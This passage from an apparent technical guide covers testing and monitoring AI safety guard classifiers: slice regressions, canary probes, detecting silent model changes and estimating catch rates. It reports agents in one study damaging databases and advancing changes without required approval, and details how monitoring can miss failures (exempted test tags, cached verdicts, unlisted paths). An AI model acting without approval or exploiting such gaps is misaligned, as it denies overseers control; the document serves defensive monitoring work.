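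Fingerprinting is of limited use for guards. A guard that returns a single label provides almost nothing to fingerprint. If the guard returns a score, a paired comparison of the raw scores is simpler and gives a similar early warning.

### Slices

The overall catch rate can stay the same while the guard gets worse at catching one group of attacks. Suppose 40 of the example guard's 400 harmful prompts are in Swahili. The old version blocks 38 of these and 342 of the other 360. The new version blocks 28 of the Swahili prompts and 352 of the others. Both versions block 380 prompts in total, but the catch rate in Swahili has fallen from 95% to 70%.

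Testers call such groups slices. Ma, Yang and Kästner argued for testing them separately in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2023). In their case study of toxicity detection, a task very close to guarding, updates to a hosted language model made results worse and affected which prompt design worked best.

*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) reports newer numbers from a different task, in which an AI agent repairs software faults. It compares versions of the agent before and after four changes, on 500 problems divided into slices.

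| Change | Problems solved, before and after | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Different model | 56.4% to 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Newer model from the same family | 71.4% to 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| First new prompt | 56.4% to 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Second new prompt | 37.8% to 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

In three of the four cases, the agent improved overall while 7 to 13 slices got worse. The second new prompt raised the success rate by almost 25 points but made a fifth of the slices worse.

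Some of those declines are probably noise. Half of the slices contain no more than five to eight problems, and Muse and colleagues count any increase in failures as a regression. They also form the slices partly by outcome, so that the old version solves nearly all or nearly none of the problems in each. Keeping only the prompts that a guard once blocked creates the same problem. A slice with a perfect score can't improve, and if each of its six problems has a 5% chance of failing at random, it will look worse in about 26% of comparisons.

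CASPER is mainly meant to save money. It runs one to four problems from each slice on the new version and predicts which slices got worse, so testers can examine those first. In the tests, this found the worse slices earlier than checking in random order did. Guard calls are much cheaper than an agent's attempt to repair software, so most teams can run every case and don't need the prediction. They can also define slices by kind of harm, language, attack technique or traffic path before looking at any results.

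Testing more slices raises the chance of a false test failure. If a team tests 20 slices and accepts a 5% risk of a false failure in each, the chance of at least one is 64%. The Holm correction, which AgentAssay applies, brings this back to 5%. The team sorts the slices' p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. If the three smallest are 0.001, 0.0026 and 0.004, only the first two count as regressions. Zhang and colleagues applied the correction separately to four groups of related questions, and 24 of their 54 comparisons remained significant.

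The correction makes small slices nearly useless for detecting regressions. With 20 slices, the lowest probability has to be 0.0025 or less. McNemar's test reaches that only with at least nine newly missed prompts if none are newly caught, so the catch rate on a slice of 20 prompts would have to fall by at least 45 percentage points. The Swahili slice, with ten newly missed prompts, would just meet the threshold.

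Non-inferiority tests, by contrast, need no correction for multiple slices if the new version must show in every slice that it is worse by no more than the margin, because a guard that is too weak in one slice has at most a 5% chance of passing. But a guard that has not regressed must then pass all 20 tests, and if each has 80% power, it does so only about 1% of the time. A practical compromise is to choose three or four slices where a regression would do the most damage, give each several hundred cases and its own margin, and use the remaining slices only to decide what to investigate.

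### What a passing result can hide

A catch rate counts every miss equally. A guard with 27 misses in 400 meets the pass mark whether it missed rude jokes or instructions for making a nerve agent. Severe cases are also rare, so they have little effect on the average. When a guard misses none of *n* independent cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. To show that a guard misses fewer than one in 10,000 of the most severe requests, a team would need to test it on about 30,000 different ones without a miss, and few teams have that many.

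Severe misses may also appear only on some runs. In Khurdi's experiments, no agent damaged the database on every run of any task. Among 13 combinations of model and task that sometimes caused damage, a single run looked clean 80% of the time on average. In the exploratory part of the study, Claude Opus 4.6 advanced a change without the required approval in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a tester needs 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. These agents ran at a temperature of 0.6, and a guard at temperature zero should vary less. Repeated runs are still worth the money for the few prompts that must never get through, and any confirmed miss on one of them should stop the release, whatever the average.

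The labels can be wrong as well. If 8 of the 400 prompts labelled harmful are in fact harmless, a perfect guard scores 98%, and an update that correctly stops blocking them looks like a regression. Label errors matter a great deal in a paired test because the result depends on very few prompts. If reviewers found that 5 of the 12 newly missed prompts were harmless, there would be 7 newly missed prompts and 3 newly caught ones, and the probability would rise from 0.018 to 0.17. Reading every prompt on which the versions disagree takes perhaps an hour. Reviewers should check both the newly missed and the newly caught prompts, without knowing which version gave which verdict.

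When a language model supplies the labels, replacing that model can change the score more than a regression would. Zhang and colleagues judged the same stored answers with two models from one provider. The model they adopted later gave a lower attack success rate, by 6.8 points on average and by 22 in the most extreme condition. Their main comparisons between conditions still had the same direction. A team can therefore compare two versions scored by the same judge, but not this month's score with last year's if the judge has changed.

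A guard can also get slowly worse without failing a test if the team compares each version only with the previous one. Suppose each release misses 8 of 1,000 attack prompts that the previous version caught, and catches 3 that it missed. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.11, so the drop is not statistically significant. The loss is at most about 1.05 points at 95% confidence, so the release also passes a non-inferiority test with a two-point margin. After ten such releases, the catch rate has fallen from 95% to 90%, and the guard misses twice as many attacks as it did at the start.

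A comparison with a fixed reference version reveals the decline, as it does for slowly falling scores in recordings. By the tenth release, the guard would miss 50 more of the 1,000 prompts than the reference did, far beyond the margin. The team should change the reference only by a deliberate decision, after reviewing the accumulated loss. The provider of a hosted guard may withdraw the reference version before a later comparison, so the team has to save that version's verdicts and scores while it can still call the model.

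## Sending canary cases through the live system

A canary suite is a small fixed set of cases with known correct verdicts that a scheduler sends regularly through the live system. It can reveal problems that arise after release, such as somebody switching the guard off for one partner's traffic. The tests scored against a pass mark help a team decide whether a new version may go live, but they usually run on a test server, so they can't detect such a change.

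A canary release is different from a canary case. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines canarying as a partial, time-limited deployment of a change, which engineers compare with the rest of the service. In its example, a faulty version fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so the overall error rate is 1%. The name comes from the caged birds that miners carried underground. *Canary Release* (2014) explains that toxic gas would kill the bird before it killed the miners.

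A canary release ends when every user has the new version, so it can't detect an update the provider makes a month later. Engineers also tend to judge it by error codes and response times, which can look normal even when the guard lets everything through. A team can combine the two methods by sending its canary suite to both the old and new versions during a canary release.

### The loop

For each case on each traffic path, the scheduler takes four steps:

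1. It sends the case through the entry point that customers use, from an ordinary account and with production settings.
2. It checks the action, for example that the user gets a block message and no answer.
3. It finds the log entry and checks that the guard model returned the expected verdict.
4. It stores the result, with the score if there is one, and alerts an engineer if there are too many failures.

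The third step matters because a harmful request can fail without the guard blocking it. If the guard is down, the protected model may still refuse the request, and to the user a refusal looks much like a block. The company's abuse team may also have suspended the account that sends the probes. In both cases, the user sees what the test expects.

### Test files and synthetic users

Antivirus companies faced a similar problem in the early 1990s. Customers wanted to check that their scanners worked, but live viruses were too dangerous to hand out. *Download Anti Malware Testfile*, from the European Institute for Computer Antivirus Research (EICAR), compares testing with a real virus to setting fire to an office dustbin to check the smoke detector. Researchers agreed instead on a harmless 68-character file that scanners treat as a virus. According to *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware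 Testing* (Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, 2016), they kept it short and printable so that a helpdesk worker could read it to a customer over the telephone.

EICAR offers the file in four versions: as a program, under a text file's name, in a zip archive, and in an archive inside another archive. A scanner may catch the program but miss the nested archive. AMTSO's *Verify if your desktop security software detects drive-by downloads of malware* tests another route by starting to download the file as soon as a browser opens the page. A guard team can likewise send one canary case along every traffic path.

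AMTSO warns that the file shows only that a scanner is installed and "awake", and doesn't prove that the scanner detects any real virus. A guard pipeline could have a similar test phrase, but if the code matches the phrase before calling the guard model, a block doesn't show that the model works. Most canary cases should be real prompts that the model has to judge.

Web companies have long run tests on live systems. Thoughtworks (2013) called it a missed opportunity when teams stop running their tests once an application is in production. *Synthetic Monitoring* (2017) describes an online car marketplace where, every five minutes, an automated browser logged in to the live site, cleared its list of favourites, searched for cars, saved two of them and checked that the counter showed two. The results went to the team's dashboard, and failures in important features could alert the engineer on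 call. *Testing in Production* (Hare-Winton and Cutler, 2016) describes how the Guardian's digital team added production tests to its ordinary monitoring.

Guard teams have published much less about this. In Google's podcast episode *The One with Parker Barnes, Felipe Tiengo Ferreira, and AI*, Barnes, a product manager for Gemini safety, advises engineers to pick a few queries where a failure would be serious and run them every time, on both the model and the whole product. Barnes also suggests watching how often a filter blocks, because a jump from 5% to 10% probably means something changed. That would catch a guard that blocks too much, but the block rate may barely move when a guard stops catching harmful requests, as in the earlier example.

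Uber has the closest documented deployment to this practice. Pal and colleagues keep a "golden" set of clear-cut cases as a minimum standard for every policy update, but they run it offline. If an update passes, they run it in shadow mode on a sample of live traffic, where its verdicts affect nobody, and then enforce its verdicts in a limited rollout (a canary release). The paper doesn't describe sending scheduled test cases with known answers through the live system.

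### Which cases to send

Any working guard blocks the plainly harmful canary cases, so if several get through, the guard is probably switched off, failing open or using a badly wrong threshold. The cases also have to be safe for the protected model to receive, since it will receive them if the guard fails. A request for a bank phishing email is a better choice than one for instructions for making a nerve agent. If the protected model is an agent that can move money, a case that asks for a fraudulent transfer should name an account the team owns.

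The suite needs plainly harmless cases too, because a pipeline that fails closed during an outage still blocks every harmful one. Red Hat also warns against testing guards only on harmful prompts.

Borderline cases score close to the threshold, so a drop in score too small to change the verdict on a plainly harmful case can change theirs. Their verdicts also flip when nothing is wrong, so the team should track their average score instead of alerting on a single flip. If the guard returns only a label, the team should track the share of runs that end in a block.

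A case for each policy category detects a fault that the other groups can miss. Suppose someone shortens the policy text and accidentally deletes the paragraph on self-harm. The guard still blocks requests for malware and phishing, so only a self-harm case will expose the deletion. If each agent has its own policy, as at Uber, each needs its own set of cases. A very long prompt with the harmful sentence at the end is also useful, because it shows whether something cuts the text off.

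The output check is harder to test from outside because the input check should stop a harmful prompt first. The team can instead set the output check to block a harmless test phrase, much like the EICAR file used to test antivirus software, and have the probe ask the assistant to repeat it. A block shows that the output check is connected, but very little about how accurately it classifies other content.

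The correct verdict for a canary case can change when the policy is deliberately revised. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company redrew the line between allowed and blocked biology content and retrained its classifier, which now blocks far fewer harmless requests. After a change like this, a canary case near the old line might need a new label, which someone should check against the written policy and approve.

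### How quickly a failure shows

Suppose the scheduler sends a round of five harmful probes along one path every hour. If a healthy guard catches 95% of them and the verdicts are independent, the chance that it misses all five is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. The first round is therefore enough to detect a guard that has stopped working.

How often that round should run depends on how much harm the team can accept between rounds. In the earlier outage example, failing open let through about 40 requests an hour that the guard would normally have stopped. With a round every five minutes, about three would get through before the first alert.

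A small fall in the catch rate takes much longer to detect. By the calculation used for pass marks, showing a drop from 95% to 92% takes about 380 probes, or more than three days at five probes an hour. In that time the guard would miss about 95 more harmful requests than usual.

If every miss triggers an alert, a healthy guard that catches 95% of the probes will cause six alerts a day on each path. The table gives the results for a rule that triggers an alert only when the guard misses at least three of the five probes in an hourly round.

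| Guard's catch rate | Chance of an alert in each round | Average time to an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (healthy) | 0.12% | 36 days |
| 92% | 0.45% | 9 days |
| 85% | 2.7% | 1.6 days |
| 50% | 50% | 2 hours |
| 0% | 100% | The first round |

This rule works well when a guard misses at least half of the cases it used to catch. It's nearly useless when the catch rate falls only to 92%, because an alert after nine days could easily be a false alarm. For small falls, the team should test the total from several days against a pass mark.

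### Repeated probes are not new cases

All these figures assume that every probe is an independent case. If the scheduler sends the same five prompts every hour for 76 hours, it has sent 380 probes but tested only five prompts. Under the formula for repeated runs, those 380 probes are equivalent to about 5.6 independent cases for the example guard with a noise floor of 1%, and about ten with a noise floor of 5%.

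Running the suite for longer doesn't help, because the regression may not affect those five prompts at all. When the catch rate falls from 95% to 92%, the guard misses about 3 of every 95 prompts it used to block. If it misses those prompts every time, and they are a random selection, there is about an 85% chance that none of the five fixed probes is among them and the suite never detects the fall. With 50 fixed probes, the chance is still 20%. Plainly harmful probes are probably even less likely than random ones to reveal the fall, because they score so far above the threshold.

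One advantage of fixed probes is that each builds up its own history. If a healthy guard misses a certain probe once in 1,000 runs, the chance of two misses in a row is one in a million, so the team can raise an alert without waiting for a third. But misses in the same round can share a cause. A ten-second network fault could make all five calls time out together, so the figure of 3 in 10 million understates how often a whole round will fail. Sending the probes one at a time, every 12 minutes, avoids this. With an alert after two misses in a row, the team would still find out within 24 minutes if the guard went down and stayed down.

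To detect small drops in the guard's performance, the scheduler can draw five new prompts an hour from a pool of 400. After 76 hours it has sent 380 different prompts, so the three-day estimate becomes realistic again. A team can run both kinds of probe together, using a few fixed probes to detect a guard that has stopped working and a rotating set to detect one that has weakened.

### Probes that get special treatment

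A probe is only useful if the pipeline handles it like a customer's request. Engineers often run probes from inside the company network with an internal account, because permission for this is easiest to get. Such a probe may test a path that no customer uses, because it skips the public gateway or because its account is on a list of trusted users whom the guard doesn't block.

Caching can also make a test result misleading. Trend Micro's *EICAR Test File* tells administrators to clear the browser's cache before they run the antivirus test. If a guard pipeline stores verdicts and reuses them for identical text, a fixed probe reaches the guard model once and then gets the stored "block" for as long as the cache keeps it, even if the model has gone down. Adding a different order number or customer name to each copy forces a new call. The scheduler can also check the log for evidence that the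 model ran.

Many teams will want to tag their probes, because the probes distort the statistics. Five harmful probes an hour on each of ten paths come to 1,200 a day, more than the 1,000 real harmful requests in the example. Anyone studying abuse trends would see the number of attacks more than double. The car marketplace in *Synthetic Monitoring* added a parameter to the web address of each test request. Every service passed the parameter on to the next and turned off its own analytics and third-party scripts when the parameter was present.

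Tagging test traffic is fine for counting visitors, but in a guard pipeline the tag could switch off the log entry that the canary suite is supposed to check, or a developer might use it to exempt test traffic from blocking. Antivirus software has this problem too. According to AMTSO, scanners rarely respond to the EICAR test file exactly as they do to real malware, and even the messages tend to differ.

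Attackers can also copy a tag. AMTSO describes a worm that began with the text of the EICAR test file. When the worm first appeared, many antivirus products identified it as the harmless test file. EICAR and the antivirus companies then tightened the test file's definition in 2003, so that only whitespace may follow the 68 known characters and the whole file may not exceed 128 characters.

Keeping the tag out of the request is safer. The scheduler can save each probe's request number in its own records, and the analysts can use those numbers to remove the probes from the statistics. If some service must see a tag, the team can send a few of the same probes without it and compare the results. A difference larger than the noise floor means the tag changed how the system handled the probes.

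### Leaks, rotation and held-out cases

Fixing a failed canary can also stop it from testing the guard model. On the podcast, Ferreira, who leads technical work on Gemini's safety team, says the fastest fix for a newly found attack is to block that exact text, but calls this brittle because it fails on any other wording. If an engineer fixes a failed canary this way, it will pass from then on, however the guard model changes.

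Antivirus companies came under the same pressure when some testers used a commercial program that produced imitation viruses. AMTSO says this forced the companies to detect those harmless files to avoid losing marks. Detecting them improved the products' scores without making customers any safer.

Canary cases can also leak into a guard's training data, which is harder to notice. Companies often train new guards on samples of production traffic, and canary cases pass through production every hour. Filtering them out is difficult. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a mechanism Anthropic used to exclude data failed repeatedly, and that some evaluations leaked into training data.

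To limit the damage, the team replaces part of the suite every month and immediately replaces any case an engineer has used to adjust the guard. A new case has no history, so it should run for about a week before it can trigger alerts. Some cases should stay fixed, because if the whole suite changes at once, the team can't tell whether a lower catch rate comes from the guard or from harder prompts.

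To detect a past leak, the team needs held-out cases that it sends rarely and never uses for tuning. Suppose the guard blocks 99 of 100 old probes but only 90 of 100 held-out ones of the same kind. If the two sets were equally hard for the guard, a gap that large in this direction would occur by chance about once in 200 tries. The guard has probably adapted to the old probes, and 90% is the better estimate of the block rate customers get.

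Held-out cases have to be truly different from the others. Pal and colleagues put near-duplicates and variants from the same attack campaign in the same set, either refinement or validation. By that standard, a reworded canary doesn't count as a new case. They also limit how many examples can come from one source, so that a single persistent attacker doesn't dominate the sample.

### Alerts that people ignore

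Even a good test suite is useless if nobody acts on its failures. Drawing on four years of work on a synthetic monitoring system at the software company Atlassian, O'Dea (2024) observes in *Synthesizing Sanity with, and in Spite of, Synthetic Monitoring* that people often blame failing tests on the monitoring, which they call flaky, misconfigured or unreliable. Google similarly warns that operators may disable or ignore a noisy check on canary releases.

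At a 95% catch rate, alerting on every miss across ten paths would produce 60 false alerts a day, and engineers would mute them. Keeping borderline cases out of the urgent alerts removes many of these. The scheduler should also report "could not test" separately when a probe never reaches the entry point, for example because its password has expired. It can retry a missed probe before alerting anyone, provided it also stores the first result, since retries hide unstable verdicts.

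A separate alert should fire when canary results stop arriving, since a crashed scheduler reports no misses. The team can test the whole chain by switching off the guard on a path that carries no customer traffic and timing how long someone takes to respond. EICAR says some companies use its test file in the same way, staging a virus incident to test their procedures.

### Paths nobody listed

The scheduler sends probes only along the paths on its list. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not consider the company's human feedback platforms as a risk surface, although its classifiers had been off there for months. A canary suite built from that report would not have probed those platforms, so it would not have detected that the classifiers were off.

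A better list of request paths starts from the protected model, because every path ends there. Suppose the model's servers count 1,000,000 requests in a day and the input check counts 950,000 calls. Sorting the other 50,000 requests by the credentials they used should show where they came from. This comparison needs no canary cases and works even for paths that nobody remembers building, but it depends on the model's servers counting every request, including those from internal tools with logging turned off.

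The company can also make unguarded paths harder to create, for instance by giving credentials for the protected model only to services that already have a guard and a canary suite. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes related steps at Anthropic, which has extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

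## Detecting a change in a hosted guard model

Canary cases can show within minutes that a hosted guard has stopped working, but take days to show a small decline. A team can often detect a change by the provider sooner, because changes to a model's weights or servers usually shift its raw output measurably, even if every verdict stays the same.

A team can use a hypothesis test to detect a change in a hosted guard model. The null hypothesis is that the model the provider now serves gives the same distribution of answers as the one the team validated. The team collects answers to the same prompts at validation and again later, then calculates how often chance alone would make the two samples differ at least this much.

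### What a version name promises

According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights and configuration behind a Claude model ID never change, and each updated version gets a new ID. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, this also applies to IDs without a date, which developers often mistake for aliases. Anthropic doesn't promise the same for the infrastructure around the model, which includes the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic. If a model's behavior changes under the same ID, Anthropic considers an update to this infrastructure the most likely cause.

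OpenAI plans to continuously upgrade the model behind its moderation endpoint, a free hosted classifier, and warns that policies based on its scores may need recalibration. If a team blocks text at a violence score of 0.8 and an upgrade lowers typical scores for violent text to 0.7, the guard stops blocking that text, even though the new model may rank texts by violence more accurately than the old one.

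*Moderation Model Changed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a notice that gave users of an earlier moderation model one day's warning of an update, which they could avoid by switching to a "stable" version. The developer who posted the notice had never specified a version and asked whether the update applied to them.

OpenAI returns a code, which its *Advanced usage* calls a system fingerprint, to signal changes on its side. The code is easy to log, but a team that wants evidence independent of OpenAI has to test the model's answers.

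### Comparing two samples of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, gave the problem its usual form. They measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token. With *k* as that count, the test statistic is

average *k* within the old sample + average *k* within the new sample − 2 × average *k* between the samples.

If the model hasn't changed, old and new answers resemble each other as much as two old ones do, and the statistic is close to zero. A permutation test shows how large a value chance could produce. It pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If 12 of the 1,000 random splits give a value at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.012.

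In the main experiments, the researchers had models continue 25 short Wikipedia passages for up to 50 tokens. With ten answers per prompt and a 5% false alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect compressed or watermarked versions of a model. The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

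For a guard that returns only "safe" or "unsafe", the statistic reduces to 2(*p* − *q*)², where *p* and *q* are the old and new probabilities of blocking a prompt. A plainly harmful prompt whose blocking probability falls from 100% to 98% contributes 0.0008, while a borderline one that falls from 50% to 20% contributes 0.18. Unless the team can see the probabilities, almost all the information comes from borderline prompts.

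### Tracking the probabilities of one token

Some providers return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its likeliest tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", request one token of output, and record these values. The values vary a little between identical requests, so the test compares averages:

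S = (1/m) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|.

Here *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the average log probabilities of token *i* in the old and new samples, and *m* is the number of different tokens that appear. A permutation test again gives the p-value.

The researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding noise. They scored each method by its ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen comparison with a changed model gives a higher test statistic than one with an unchanged model. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. With ten responses on each side of a comparison, log probability tracking scored 0.915 and Model Equality Testing scored 0.670. Log probability tracking reliably detected the removal of about one weight in a thousand, while Model Equality Testing needed about half the weights to be removed.

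They also tracked 189 live endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. To avoid false alarms, they reported a change only when the statistic exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. This is only partly because most of the endpoints served such models. By the paper's counts, Azure, OpenAI and xAI together had about 0.3 suspected changes per endpoint per year, compared with about 1.1 for the other seven providers.

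Nobody knows how many of the 37 suspected changes were real. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two didn't reply and two declined to give details. The monitor also compared each day only with the day before, so it could miss a slow drift.

The method is limited mainly by access to log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that answered on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, returned them. A moderation endpoint that returns scores is easier to monitor because a team can apply the same test to the scores.

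### Prompts that sit on a border

If the provider returns only text, a team can look for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for first place. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, call these border inputs. If the leading token's logit is ahead by *d* and the temperature is *T*, the model picks it over its rival with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)).

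At a temperature of 0.01, two top tokens with exactly tied logits each have a 50% chance of being sampled, and a change that moves the gap between them to 0.05 raises one token's chance to 99.3%. On an ordinary prompt with a gap of 1, the same change makes no visible difference. The researchers prove that as the temperature approaches zero, small changes become easier to detect on tied prompts and nearly impossible to detect on others. Exact ties should be rare in theory, but rounding and varying server load make near-ties behave like exact ties.

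The method finds border inputs by sending random one-token inputs three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that get different answers. A search of 1,000 inputs found at least one border input on 73% of 131 commercial endpoints. The method then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a reference. Each later check collects three new answers per input, 15 in all.

The simplest method would raise an alarm whenever a token appears in one sample but not the other. However, when two tokens are equally likely, three answers are all the same 25% of the time, so at least one of the five inputs would raise a false alarm in about 76% of checks. Ten answers per input would lower this to about 1%. The researchers instead averaged the change in token frequencies across the five inputs, which achieved a ROC-AUC of 0.9 on altered open models.

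A live run covered 53 endpoints, each checked once a day for 23 days. A change counted only if the average stayed low for at least four days and then high for at least four more, which prevents many false alarms but delays detection. Eight endpoints met this rule. For one of them, the provider's public changelog confirmed that it had replaced a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a different 14-billion-parameter model.

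A guard team may already have border inputs for its own policy in the test prompts whose verdicts flip at temperature zero. These prompts are poorly suited to urgent canary alerts but very sensitive to changes in the model. They also show whether borderline verdicts moved towards "safe" or "unsafe", which a random letter can't show.

### Comparing the style of longer answers

In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) compare features of the text such as word count, sentiment and vocabulary. They use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, for example between the shares of old and new answers under 100 words. They generated 22,000 fictional reviews, news stories and tweets with each of five older OpenAI models.

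Word count was the most sensitive feature. With 11,000 texts per sample, it detected a 3% change in the mixture of two models 97% of the time, but never a 2% change. Doubling the sample size raised detection of the 2% change to 84%. When the researchers compared two samples from the same model on a measure of how predictable the text was, none of the five tests raised a false alarm.

The method could work for a reasoning guard, whose explanations have a measurable length and style, but not for a guard that returns only a one-word label. It also needs far more text than the other methods. In a smaller test, it used 3,000 book reviews to detect a sentence hidden in a Llama model's system prompt. The sentence told the model to ignore the claim that it was the "darkest and saddest" model ever. This made the reviews less positive, but so did a version that said "brightest and happiest", so a team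 can't infer a hidden instruction's effect from its wording.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that needs only very short answers. It sends 800 requests of a few tokens each, converts the answers into vectors, and compares them with a baseline. It raised an alarm at the next check for four of five planted types of change, including compression and a new model version. A drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks to detect.

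An hourly test with a 5% false alarm rate would raise about 438 false alarms a year on an unchanged model. Leshin and colleagues' monitor therefore accumulates evidence from successive checks with a method that allows for repeated testing, much as Wald's sequential test does for pass marks.

### What a year of monitoring costs

The table compares the methods. The costs assume hourly sampling at the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

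| Method | What the team must be able to see | Requests | Detection | False alarms | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities | 1 per hour | ROC-AUC 0.915 | Unknown on live endpoints | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | The first output token | 15 per check | ROC-AUC 0.9 | Unknown on live endpoints | $2.20 |
| Model Equality Testing | Up to 50 tokens of text | 250 per sample | 77% median power | 5%, set in advance | $146 |
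| Behavioural fingerprints | A few tokens of text | 800 per check | 4 of 5 changes at the next check | None reported in controlled tests | Not reported |
| Text features | Longer texts | 11,000 or more per sample | 97% for a 3% mixture change | None in five checks | Not reported |

The first two costs differ mainly because one method sends one request an hour and the other sends 15. The cheaper method needs several hours to collect ten new responses, so it reacts more slowly. In the study of border inputs, a version of Model Equality Testing tuned to run at temperature zero reached a ROC-AUC of 0.88 for $67 a year. The two studies used different sets of models and changes, so the scores of 0.915 and 0.9 don't show which method is better.

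These prices are low because the probes are short. If each probe included a 2,000-token policy text, one request an hour would cost about $53 a year at the same rates, and 15 an hour would cost about $790. A team that writes its own policy prompt can leave it out of these probes, because a change to the model's weights usually affects short prompts too.

All these methods work poorly when only some requests go to a different model. If a provider sends 5% of requests to a cheaper one, a check with 15 requests has a 46% chance of never reaching it. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that the claimed model would be very unlikely to write. Partial substitution adds such outliers, while a changed temperature or system prompt shifts the whole batch of answers.

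If the guard is open-weight, the team can also run its own copy of the validated model as a reference. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that generates about 100 answers per prompt on the reference copy and ranks the hosted model's answer among them by probability. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely.

### Changed does not mean worse

In December 2025, the monitor that Leshin and colleagues built raised an alarm for a model hosted by Parasail. The company confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. The alarm had detected a real change, but nothing in the study suggests that the model's answers got worse. Neither this monitor nor log probability tracking can distinguish a change of hardware from a change of model.

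Missing a real change is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. If a provider starts truncating long inputs, a guard may miss more harmful text, but its response to "x" stays the same. A provider could also retrain a guard with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. In experiments by Chauvin and colleagues, one LoRA step moved a model's weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning, and every detection method they tested had trouble detecting such updates.

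An alarm should therefore start a test of the guard's verdicts. The team can immediately rerun its labelled cases and make a paired comparison with the verdicts it stored at validation, which requires no new labels. The 189 monitored endpoints averaged 0.86 suspected changes a year, so most teams could rerun all their cases after every alarm. This would be impractical for a few providers. Leshin and colleagues found that nearly every check of one model at the host DeepInfra triggered an alarm in November 2025, while the same model on its creator's own servers triggered none.

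### Estimating the catch rate from few labels

The old test cases may no longer resemble what customers send, so the team may also want to know how much harm the guard catches in current traffic. That requires people, or a trusted judge model, to label some of that traffic.

Sandoval and Topcu's *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) studies how to monitor and repair safety classifiers with few labels. With 300 labelled items, its estimates of the catch rate had a standard error of 3 to 7 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a fall from 95% to 70% but not from 95% to 92%. Its datasets also contained far more harmful content than ordinary traffic does. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a random sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of containing any harmful ones.

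The solution is to label more of the requests that are likely to be informative and then correct for the uneven sampling. The estimated number of harmful requests is

Σ Nₕ × (harmful requests found in group h / requests labelled in group h),

where *Nₕ* is the size of group *h*. Marsigli (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combines such groups with unequal sampling probabilities inside each one. Under mild conditions, this gives unbiased estimates with a smaller average error than either technique alone, even if the team's guess about where the errors lie is imperfect.

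Out of a million requests, the example guard blocks 20,930, 950 of them correctly, and misses 50 harmful ones. Suppose a second guard model checks the passed requests and flags 2,000, including 40 of the misses. The team labels 500 of the blocked requests and 500 of the flagged ones. It should find about 23 harmful requests in the first group and 10 in the second, which scale up to about 950 and 40. The estimated catch rate is 950 / 990, or 96%, with a standard error of about 1.3 points. A random sample of 1,000 requests from all traffic would have contained about one harmful request.

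The true catch rate is 95%. The estimate is slightly too high because it leaves out the other ten misses, which neither guard flagged, but it still works for comparisons over time. If the true rate fell to 85% and the second guard still flagged four in five misses, the estimate would fall to about 88%.

According to Sandoval and Topcu, guard models tend to give confident "safe" verdicts to the harmful items they miss. The guard's own score is therefore little help in finding those items, and labeling only the passed requests that scored closest to the threshold would probably miss many of them.

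### When the guard depends on another model

Some guards are small classifiers that take as input another model's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. An update to that model can make the guard perform worse even if the classifier is unchanged.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated this with 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic. They trained a simple classifier on embeddings from small Qwen models, then added noise to the embeddings of the test comments and left the classifier unchanged. Its ROC-AUC, the probability that it scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than chance.

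The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8. Noise pushes some scores far to the wrong side of the decision boundary, and the classifier assigns high confidence to any score far from the boundary. A dashboard of average confidence would therefore have shown only a small drop even though the guard was useless.

The noise Sahoo and colleagues added turns the embedding by about 31 degrees, not the roughly one degree they describe. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 coordinates, which gives a total length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, against an embedding of length 1. A one-degree turn would need noise about 30 times smaller.

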